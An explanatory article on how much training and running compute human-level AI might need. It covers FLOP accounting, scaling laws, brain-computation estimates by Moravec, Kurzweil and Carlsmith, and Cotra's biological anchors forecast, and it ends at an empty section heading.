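# How much training compute human-level AI needs: the estimates, computing overhang, and the case for small-compute breakthroughs

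## What it means to say that an AI system "needs" a certain amount of compute

Compute is the work that computer chips do, measured in arithmetic operations. Building AI systems takes a great deal of it. Since the 1980s, people have therefore forecast human-level AI by estimating how much compute it would take and when somebody will be able to afford that much. Human-level AI, which many call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do the cognitive work humans do. The estimates differ by many factors of ten. Some of that spread comes from ignorance about brains and learning, but a fair amount comes from people using the same unit to answer different questions.

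### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures total work, while FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, puts the top speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. People usually compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^25 is two orders of magnitude more than 10^23.

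Training compute is the total FLOP that go into producing a model. Running compute, or inference compute, is the FLOP/s it takes to operate the model afterwards. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The cost follows a simple rule:

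training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explain where the six comes from. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so:

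6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

A single RTX 4090 at top speed would take about 120 years to train GPT-3. Running the trained model takes only the forward pass, about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The same card could do the arithmetic for more than 200 tokens a second, though its memory is far too small to hold the model.

The rule is an approximation. It leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, which Brown and colleagues put at under 10% of total compute for the models they looked at. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only some of the parameters are used for any given token, and only those count. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and learns from how well it did, also takes compute to generate the text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for each generated token,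 or 10 if a second, reference copy of the model also has to process the text.

When a developer keeps the parameter count secret, outsiders can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. That share is typically 30–50% in large runs, according to *Estimation*, the methods page for a database of AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gives each entry an error band, from a factor of 3 either way up to a factor of 31 for the most speculative entries, which include GPT-4.

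Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as parameters and data grow, and they call the formulas they fit to this trend scaling laws. A common form is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that remains at any scale, and the other letters are constants fitted to many training runs. For a fixed amount of compute, some combination of N and D gives the lowest error. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that the two should grow roughly in proportion. By one of their methods, a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, and one with 1 trillion parameters on 26.5 trillion. A model 100 times as large therefore takes about 10,000 times as much compute to train, as Barak (2022)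 points out in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*. But a scaling law predicts error on text, not whether a model can do a lawyer's job, so anyone who uses one to estimate the compute for human-level AI needs some other way to relate that error to the ability to do such work.

Developers often depart from the best split on purpose. Someone who expects to serve a model to millions of people will happily overspend on training to get a smaller model, because every answer then costs less. Two recent models, with training figures from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, make the trade visible next to GPT-3:

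| Model | Parameters working on each token | Training tokens | Training compute | FLOP to process one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 × 10^9 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion (of 400 billion) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^10 |

Qwen3-4B took nearly three times as much compute to train as GPT-3, and costs about one forty-fourth as much to run.

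### A requirement has a date

GPT-3 was trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but its performance did not require that much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as Epoch AI notes in a newsletter on software progress. By then, a model could have matched GPT-3's score with less compute. Part of this saving was available almost immediately and required no new kind of network. According to the same fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 4.3 trillion tokens (another of their methods gives 12 trillion), but GPT-3 was trained on 0.3 trillion. OpenAI would have used its compute more effectively by training a smaller model on more text.

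So "needs" has to mean something like this. The compute requirement for a capability is the smallest amount of training compute with which somebody using the algorithms of a stated date could reach it. Write C(k, a) for the training compute that algorithm a takes to reach capability k, and A(t) for the set of algorithms that people know at date t. Then the requirement is

R(k, t) = the minimum of C(k, a) over all a in A(t)

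The compute requirement R is the least training compute that would reach a given capability using any algorithm in A(t), the set of algorithms known at date t. R depends on both the capability and the date, so an estimate that specifies only one is incomplete. People rarely forget a good algorithm, so A(t) grows and R falls or stays the same. For recent language models, most estimates have R falling several-fold each year, with very wide error bars. If no algorithm known at date t would reach the capability at any scale, R is infinite and more chips will not help.

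"Algorithm" here covers the training data and the whole training recipe as well as the design of the network. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what researchers have been measuring as algorithmic progress.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report is one of the most influential forecasts of this kind. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model "using 2020 machine learning architectures and algorithms", and treated later improvements separately, as one of the factors that make that amount more affordable. Others combine compute and these improvements into one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If methods have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a run of 10^24 FLOP today counts as 10^25 in 2020 terms. This measure assumes that the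 gain is the same for small and large runs, which is probably not true of some improvements.

The training compute a system needs also depends on how people run the model. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a 2026 evaluation on unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup that let it carry notes forward, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The model and its training compute were the same in both cases, so whether that compute was enough for a near-perfect score depended on the software around the model.

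### Four different quantities

Somebody who asks how much compute human-level AI needs may be after any of four things.

One is the training compute of the first human-level system, which matters most for predicting when that system will arrive. It can be no lower than R at the time the system is built, and it could be much higher, since the first builders will not have spent years making training more efficient. Byrnes thinks it is very much open to question whether the first system will barely fit on the world's largest computing cluster, as is commonly assumed. Researchers collectively do far more tinkering on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group could find an algorithm that scales much better, and might then take it to human level on the machines it already has.

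Another is the least compute that could ever suffice, which is where R would end up if people eventually found every possible algorithm. Some guesses are very low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Byrnes quotes, thinks a superintelligence could probably make a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, think as well as a human. He thinks the best humans could manage might be AGI on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Both guesses are about running such a system, not training it, and Byrnes doubts the first because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. Someone who accepts both guesses can still expect the first human-level system to fill a data centre, because that system would use only the algorithms people had found by then.

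The computing speed needed to run a human-level system is a third quantity, and forecasters disagree about it too. Byrnes gave 75% odds that one RTX 4090 would be enough for human-level thinking at human speed, once people had spent a few years refining the algorithm. The median forecast at the time on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, was that five years after the first demonstration, such a system would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about three and a half orders of magnitude more than the card provides.

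Knowing how much compute an AI system needs to run would not settle how much it needs to train. Byrnes compares two values for the ratio of training compute to one year of running compute. The human ratio is about 20, because raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the brain computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, the writer Holden Karnofsky put the ratio at "several hundred million". A system that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s uses about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Training it would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP at the human ratio, a fifth of what GPT-3 took, and about 10^30 FLOP at a ratio of 300 million. Byrnes has no great explanation for the gap beyond the thought that the algorithms differ.

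Finally, developing a system also takes compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the common measure as the FLOP required to train the final version of a system, which excludes failed runs, small-scale tests and abandoned designs. Researchers rely partly on this work to find better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post, counts compute for experiments as an input to algorithmic progress alongside researchers' labour, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build their forecast on a model in which investment in compute spills over into better algorithms. If they are right, a recipe that trains on one machine in a week may still be the product of years of experiments on thousands of machines. The training requirement measures only the compute needed to repeat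 the recipe, which may be far less than it took to find it.

### What counts as human level

The capability, k, is at least as hard to specify as the date. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the release of GPT-6 Astra by declaring that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Without a definition of AGI, no one can estimate how much compute it needs.

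One way to define human-level AI is by a set of tests. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, describe AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on human ability tests, and score an AI on ten components worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the weakest areas. This approach is appealing because anyone can check the result. Barak considers a high exam or IQ score no more meaningful than playing chess well, and would rather ask whether a system could work as an above-average employee in many industries.

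The choice of comparison group also matters. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a Google DeepMind scale that compares AI with people skilled at the task. On this scale, a "competent AGI" beats half of them and an "expert AGI" beats 90%. The choice of definition shifts forecasts by years. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first "general" one, under stricter criteria, in November 2030.

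Byrnes sets a much higher bar, the ability to invent new science and technology on a par with John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. Byrnes's figure for running such a system is thousands of times lower than the Metaculus forecast of the time, even though that forecast was for an easier target. Byrnes suggests that the different definitions may partly explain the gap. A scaled-up version of the language models of 2023 might pass the easier tests by brute force, but it might have to be huge. Byrnes was confident that no such model would reach von Neumann's level without important new ideas, which would also let the resulting system run on little compute.

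Under the definition above, the compute requirement for passing the tests in 2023 may have been enormous but finite, while the requirement for matching von Neumann was infinite. The latter would drop to something modest once someone had the right algorithm. On any given date, a harder target that includes an easier one needs at least as much compute. It can appear to need less only when the two estimates assume algorithms from different years.

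## How much the human brain computes

The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so most forecasts of human-level AI start from a guess at how much computing the brain does. These guesses are for running compute, measured in FLOP/s or a similar unit.

### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's connections

The roboticist Hans Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, after finding that his mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked theory. Moravec, who thought the hardware was the problem, compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^12 operations per second, a million times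 what AI researchers' machines could do. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years.

For his book *Mind Children* (1988) he started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its job was well enough understood to compare with computer vision. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or movement in one patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the arithmetic. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina handles about ten images a second, so:

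10^6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec first scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by the number of neurons, which gave 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which raised his estimate to 10^14.

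He then extended the falling price of computing until it met the target. In *Mind Children* a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 by about 2020 or 2030. With the larger target and newer price data, a $1,000 machine would reach 10^14 by about 2030, or simply "in the 2020s", as Moravec (1998) put it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose best-known date for human-level machines is 2029, reasoned in much the same way. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collects his figures. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections between neurons by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he also got 10^14 by scaling up from a program that locates sounds, and 10^15 by scaling up from a simulated patch of the cerebellum.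 He allowed up to 10^19 for a simulation good enough to preserve someone's personality.

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good, and if anything too cautious. By 2020 an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip costing about $10,000, performed about 10^14 FLOP/s, ten times the *Mind Children* target at the price Moravec had named. But nobody in 2020 had a human-level program to run on it. Both men knew that software was a separate problem. Moravec argued that computer power determined the pace of progress, and that researchers would work out the algorithms as their machines became more powerful.

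### Counting spikes

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much the human brain computes. He puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's machinery well enough to do what the brain does.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons. They communicate mostly through brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. The basic sum is:

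FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

Low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

High: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

The synapse count is uncertain by about a factor of ten. Estimates of the firing rate are based largely on the brain's energy use, since spikes take a lot of energy. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assumed rates around 100 per second, which is a large part of why they were higher. If each of Kurzweil's 10^14 connections calculated only when a spike arrived, and spikes arrived at Carlsmith's rates, his estimate of 2 × 10^16 would drop to between 10^13 and 10^14.

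The FLOP per spike is the hardest input to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. But a real spike's effect varies over time, which one researcher allows 40 FLOP for, and synapses also change strength as the brain learns. Carlsmith's 100 FLOP is meant to cover both with some margin. He counts learning among the largest uncertainties because neuroscientists disagree about how the brain does it.

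Brain estimates must also include the compute that determines when a neuron fires, which depends enormously on which model of a neuron is good enough. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model uses equations for the flow of ions through the cell membrane. Eugene Izhikevich devised a model that reproduces many of the same firing patterns with much less compute. At the high end, Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a very detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it well.

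| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated 100 times a second | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | about 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith guesses that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is already more detailed than necessary, and he has the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree. He gives the seven-layer result limited weight because a smaller network might do the same job, and because the researchers were trying to predict the neuron's voltage and every spike very precisely, and the brain's performance may not depend on that precision. Still, if dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs) do compute that much, the estimate would rise by several orders of magnitude.

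The estimate also depends on how synaptic operations are counted. Carlsmith counts them only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second whether or not a spike arrives, which at one FLOP per update comes to 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP per second. A smaller change, such as assuming an average firing rate of 10 spikes per second, would raise the top of the range by one order of magnitude. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 is therefore not a confidence interval. Carlsmith calls his choices of "low" and "high" unprincipled and says he rounded aggressively.

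### Three other routes to a number

Moravec's retina calculation uses the functional method, which estimates the brain's computation by scaling up from a part whose job a machine can already do. Carlsmith applied the method to newer neural networks that predict the retina's output spikes. They imply 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The estimates differ partly because the retina does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating motion and adapting to light. Some of the difference probably also comes from trying to reproduce exact spikes, which may take far more arithmetic than detecting an edge.

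Carlsmith also based an estimate on an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. If the classifier does 1% of the visual cortex's work and would need 100 times the compute to be as good as a person, the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He admits the inputs are more or less made up, and compares the exercise to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Other assumptions give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

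The limit method looks for a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second, at most

If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to stand in for such a step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain. Physics does not guarantee the first assumption, because a computer can in principle do complicated work while erasing very little. But the brain shows no sign of such efficiency, since a typical spike in the cortex gives off at least ten billion times the minimum heat from erasing one bit. This makes 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s fairly believable as an upper limit and suggests that the real figure is far lower.

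The communication method estimates the brain's computing power by comparing how quickly brains and computers move information. On Paul Christiano's rough figures, a V100 GPU moves data faster than the brain over both short and long distances. If the brain's ratio of computation to communication is the same as the V100's, the brain performs no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts made a similar comparison with supercomputers and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate and puts little weight on them.

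Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

The amount of computation the brain does is enough for human-level intelligence, but it may not be the minimum, just as an old bridge may contain more bricks than a bridge needs.

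### Simulating a brain and matching its performance

One way to estimate how much computing a pocket calculator does is to count its transistors and work out how many operations it would take to simulate each one. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has about 3,000 transistors, by one estimate, so simulating it would take thousands of operations for a single multiplication. Another way is to count the operations a computer needs to multiply the same two numbers directly, which is one.

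Carlsmith does this calculation for the V100, a chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock speed of about 10^9 cycles per second. Assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so counting parts overstates its computing power 200,000-fold.

The mechanistic method also counts parts, and they may be the wrong parts to count. If so, the estimate is too high, but nobody knows by how much. Synapses differ from transistors, so there is no particular reason to expect the same factor of 200,000, which would reduce 10^15 FLOP/s to 5 × 10^9. There is some direct evidence that individual neurons are too fine a level of detail. One study Carlsmith cites suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Neurons are noisy, and the brain may use large groups of them to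 represent something that a digital computer could store as one reliable number. Carlsmith finds it plausible that less than 10^13 FLOP/s would be enough, even for a fairly brain-like model.

How much less compute a machine could use than the brain also depends on the task. A person multiplying two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a huge number of spikes to do the work of one FLOP, but evolution did not shape brains for arithmetic. Brains may waste much less on the tasks it did shape them for, such as seeing, moving and dealing with other people. Christiano expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. If so, a machine that had to do everything a person can do could not use much less compute than the brain, though a machine that only had to do mathematics might.

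Simulating a brain takes far more compute. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for the behavior of single molecules. These estimates are for copying a brain's workings, whereas Moravec estimated the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behavior. Moravec's question is the right one for forecasting human-level AI, and a figure from a brain simulation project is at best a loose upper bound on the answer.

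### When memory runs out first

All of these estimates make the big assumption that the computer has enough memory and can move data to its processors fast enough to keep them busy. If the brain stores what it knows in 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, at roughly one byte each, a machine that copied this would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Ten V100s supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but each holds only about 0.03 terabytes, so it would take 3,000 to 30,000 of them to hold the synapses, and most of their processing capacity would go unused. When Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes he needed for the synapses, so his program regenerated the network's wiring at every time step.

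This objection changes the size and price of the machine but not the FLOP/s figure. It also relies on counting parts, so the calculator problem applies here too. A program that does the brain's job differently might need to store much less. Byrnes must believe something like this, since he thinks one gaming card would probably be enough.

### Speed without a program

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at the Hodgkin-Huxley rate of a million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating its nervous system would take about 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, less than a third of Moravec's estimate for one retina. Yet as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like a real worm across a wide range of situations. Faster chips would not have solved this problem, because researchers did not know enough about what the neurons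 do.

Machine learning can produce programs that nobody knows how to write. Training one image classifier that Carlsmith mentions took about a billion times as much compute as using it to label a single picture. Carlsmith meant his estimate of the brain's speed to be an input to Cotra's 2020 estimate of training compute.

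## The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative model. She defined this as a single AI model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she took to mean raising economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

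Cotra first needed R(k, 2020), where k is a transformative model. Nobody could measure it because nobody had trained such a model, so she guessed from biology. She used six anchors, each a different estimate of the compute it took to produce a human brain, or would take to train something as large. Each anchor gave a wide probability distribution, and the medians run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

### Childhood and evolution

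The lifetime anchor is the compute a brain does while its owner grows up. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become fully productive, the sum is:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. It is ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, in the largest training run of 2019.

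Cotra did not think anyone could match a child's efficiency with 2020 algorithms, so she raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27, a factor she called "somewhat arbitrary". GPT-3 had already read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes, yet neither was anywhere near transformative. Babies probably also start with knowledge that evolution built in, such as the fact that objects have edges. She also drew on Paul Christiano's rough comparison of natural things with their man-made counterparts, which tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy use but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on the cost of making them. Training a model is more like making something than running it.

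AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and if a transformative model needed little more compute than AlphaStar, some company would probably have built one already. She therefore also set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and lowered the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with the largest reductions at the low end. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%.

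For the evolution anchor she assumed that human-designed training is no more efficient than natural selection, so that a training run has to repeat the whole search. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or 10^16 seconds in round numbers. To estimate the computation going on in each of those seconds, Cotra counted worms. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any moment, and each nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP/s:

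10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Leaving out every animal with a proper brain is more reasonable than it sounds. The brains of all 7 billion people add up to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and people did not exist for nearly all of those 600 million years.

Cotra thought researchers could do better than evolution, which used far larger populations than necessary and selected for survival, a very noisy test of intelligence. She left the median at 10^41 anyway, partly to account for computation she had left out, such as simulating the DNA of ancestors with hardly any neurons. She gave this anchor a weight of 10%.

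The two estimates are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Training a neural network from random initial weights accomplishes part of what evolution did and part of what a child does by learning, and neither calculation shows how much of each.

### Neural networks and horizon length

Most of the weight, 65%, went to three anchors that ignore how nature produced the brain. They estimate what it would cost to train an artificial network of roughly the brain's size with the methods of 2020:

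training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model spends taking in as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for someone reading). H is the horizon length in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, and a model of that size needs K × P^α data points. Cotra estimated from existing networks that α is about 0.8 and K is about 1,700.

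She set F at 10^16, ten times the brain's speed, because artificial networks would probably be somewhat less efficient than brains. To convert F into a number of parameters, she noted that a typical network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it produces an output. A model working at human speed might produce an output between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second, for example. These ranges give 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, and her median was 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

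Horizon length is the hard part. It is the amount of experience a model has to go through before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, a second is enough. For a model that runs a company, it might take years. Every data point lasts one horizon, so doubling H doubles the cost of training. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, called this her biggest source of uncertainty, and cut the range into three bands:

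- short, from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds
- medium, from 1,000 to 1 million seconds, with a median of about nine hours
- long, from 1 million to 1 billion seconds, with a median of about a year

With central values for everything, the long horizon works out as:

10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

Cotra's median is 10^38. The match is worse for the short horizon, where the same multiplication gives 2 × 10^32 but her median is 10^31. The figures can differ because she worked with whole distributions, and multiplying their central values doesn't necessarily give the median of the result.

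Cotra argued that a transformative model might need a horizon of a year because it would have to learn new jobs or new fields of research about as fast as a person does. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters, is much slower than that. AlphaStar needed 400,000 years of play to learn a game that professionals master in a few. Cotra doubted that anybody would soon design a much faster method by hand, and expected that the training itself would have to produce a model that learns quickly, which researchers call meta-learning. But finding out which of two models learns better requires letting both learn something, and that takes time. In evolution, each such test took about a generation, which for our ancestors meant months or years.

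She worked through the smaller case of a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game in an hour, as a person can. She assumed a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With a horizon of one hour, the formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. At that price, it was unsurprising that nobody had built such a model.

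There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward behaviour that tends to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long task may break up into short steps that a model can learn separately. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI trained a system to play Dota 2, another strategy game, with a horizon of about two minutes, and it beat people at games that last about twenty minutes.

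Cotra's estimates depend heavily on how far skills carry over between tasks. In one simple model, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the effective horizon is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. She thought the medium horizon most likely, at 30%, compared with 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long.

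### The genome anchor and the combined estimate

Evolution searched through possible genomes rather than possible brains, and a genome is far smaller than the brain it produces. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so the genome anchor gives the model only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte, while keeping the brain-sized F of 10^16. The horizon is long, from one to 32 years, because the search is for the kind of ability that evolution selected for. The anchor's median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

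Cotra was sceptical of the genome anchor. Nobody knew how to design a network that does so much computation with so few parameters, and anyone who could would already have been saving a lot of money. The video game case also counts against it. Mice have genomes about as large as ours, so if genome size determined the cost of training, a model that learns games in an hour would have cost a little over $2 million, and somebody would probably have trained one. She gave the anchor a weight of 10%, mostly because the genome might still indicate how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long.

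| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | (no estimate) | 10% |

The figures in the table are Cotra's own, and other accounts give some of them differently. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons and centres those horizons on 10^32 and 10^37. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives 10^45 for evolution.

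### From a requirement to a date

A transformative model becomes affordable in the first year t when

R(k, t) ≤ largest training budget × FLOP per dollar

All three quantities change over time. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum posts, reports that Cotra assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of a million. She capped spending on the largest training run at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. By comparison, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.5% of American GDP for four years. Her projection starts in 2025 with a $1 billion run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and she assumed the budget would double every two years until it neared the cap.

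She based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark like AlexNet's and nobody could yet measure progress towards such a model. For the lifetime anchor, the compute requirement halves every 3.5 years and can fall at most a hundredfold. For the medium horizon, it halves every two years and can fall at most a thousandfold, and for evolution it can fall at most a hundred-thousandfold.

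A rough version of the sum for 2050 shows how the pieces fit together. It uses hard caps where Cotra used curves that flatten gradually:

FLOP per dollar: 4 × 10^17 × 2^10 ≈ 4 × 10^20

Budget: 1% of a $51 trillion economy ≈ $5 × 10^11

Largest affordable run: 4 × 10^20 × 5 × 10^11 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

US GDP would reach $51 trillion in 2050 if it grew 3% a year from 2020. By then the medium-horizon requirement has fallen from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31, which is affordable. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome medians are affordable too. The long-horizon median is around 10^34, out of reach by a factor of 50 or more, and the evolution median is much further out of reach. The four affordable anchors have 65% of the weight, but the total probability that training is affordable is lower because each anchor is a wide distribution that extends well past its median.

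The full model gives a 47% chance that a transformative AI model is affordable before 2050 and a 78% chance before 2100, according to Epoch AI. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. She also thought the model overstated the chances for the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles could get in the way, and understated them for later in the century, when researchers would probably have found other routes.

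### Whether biology is any guide

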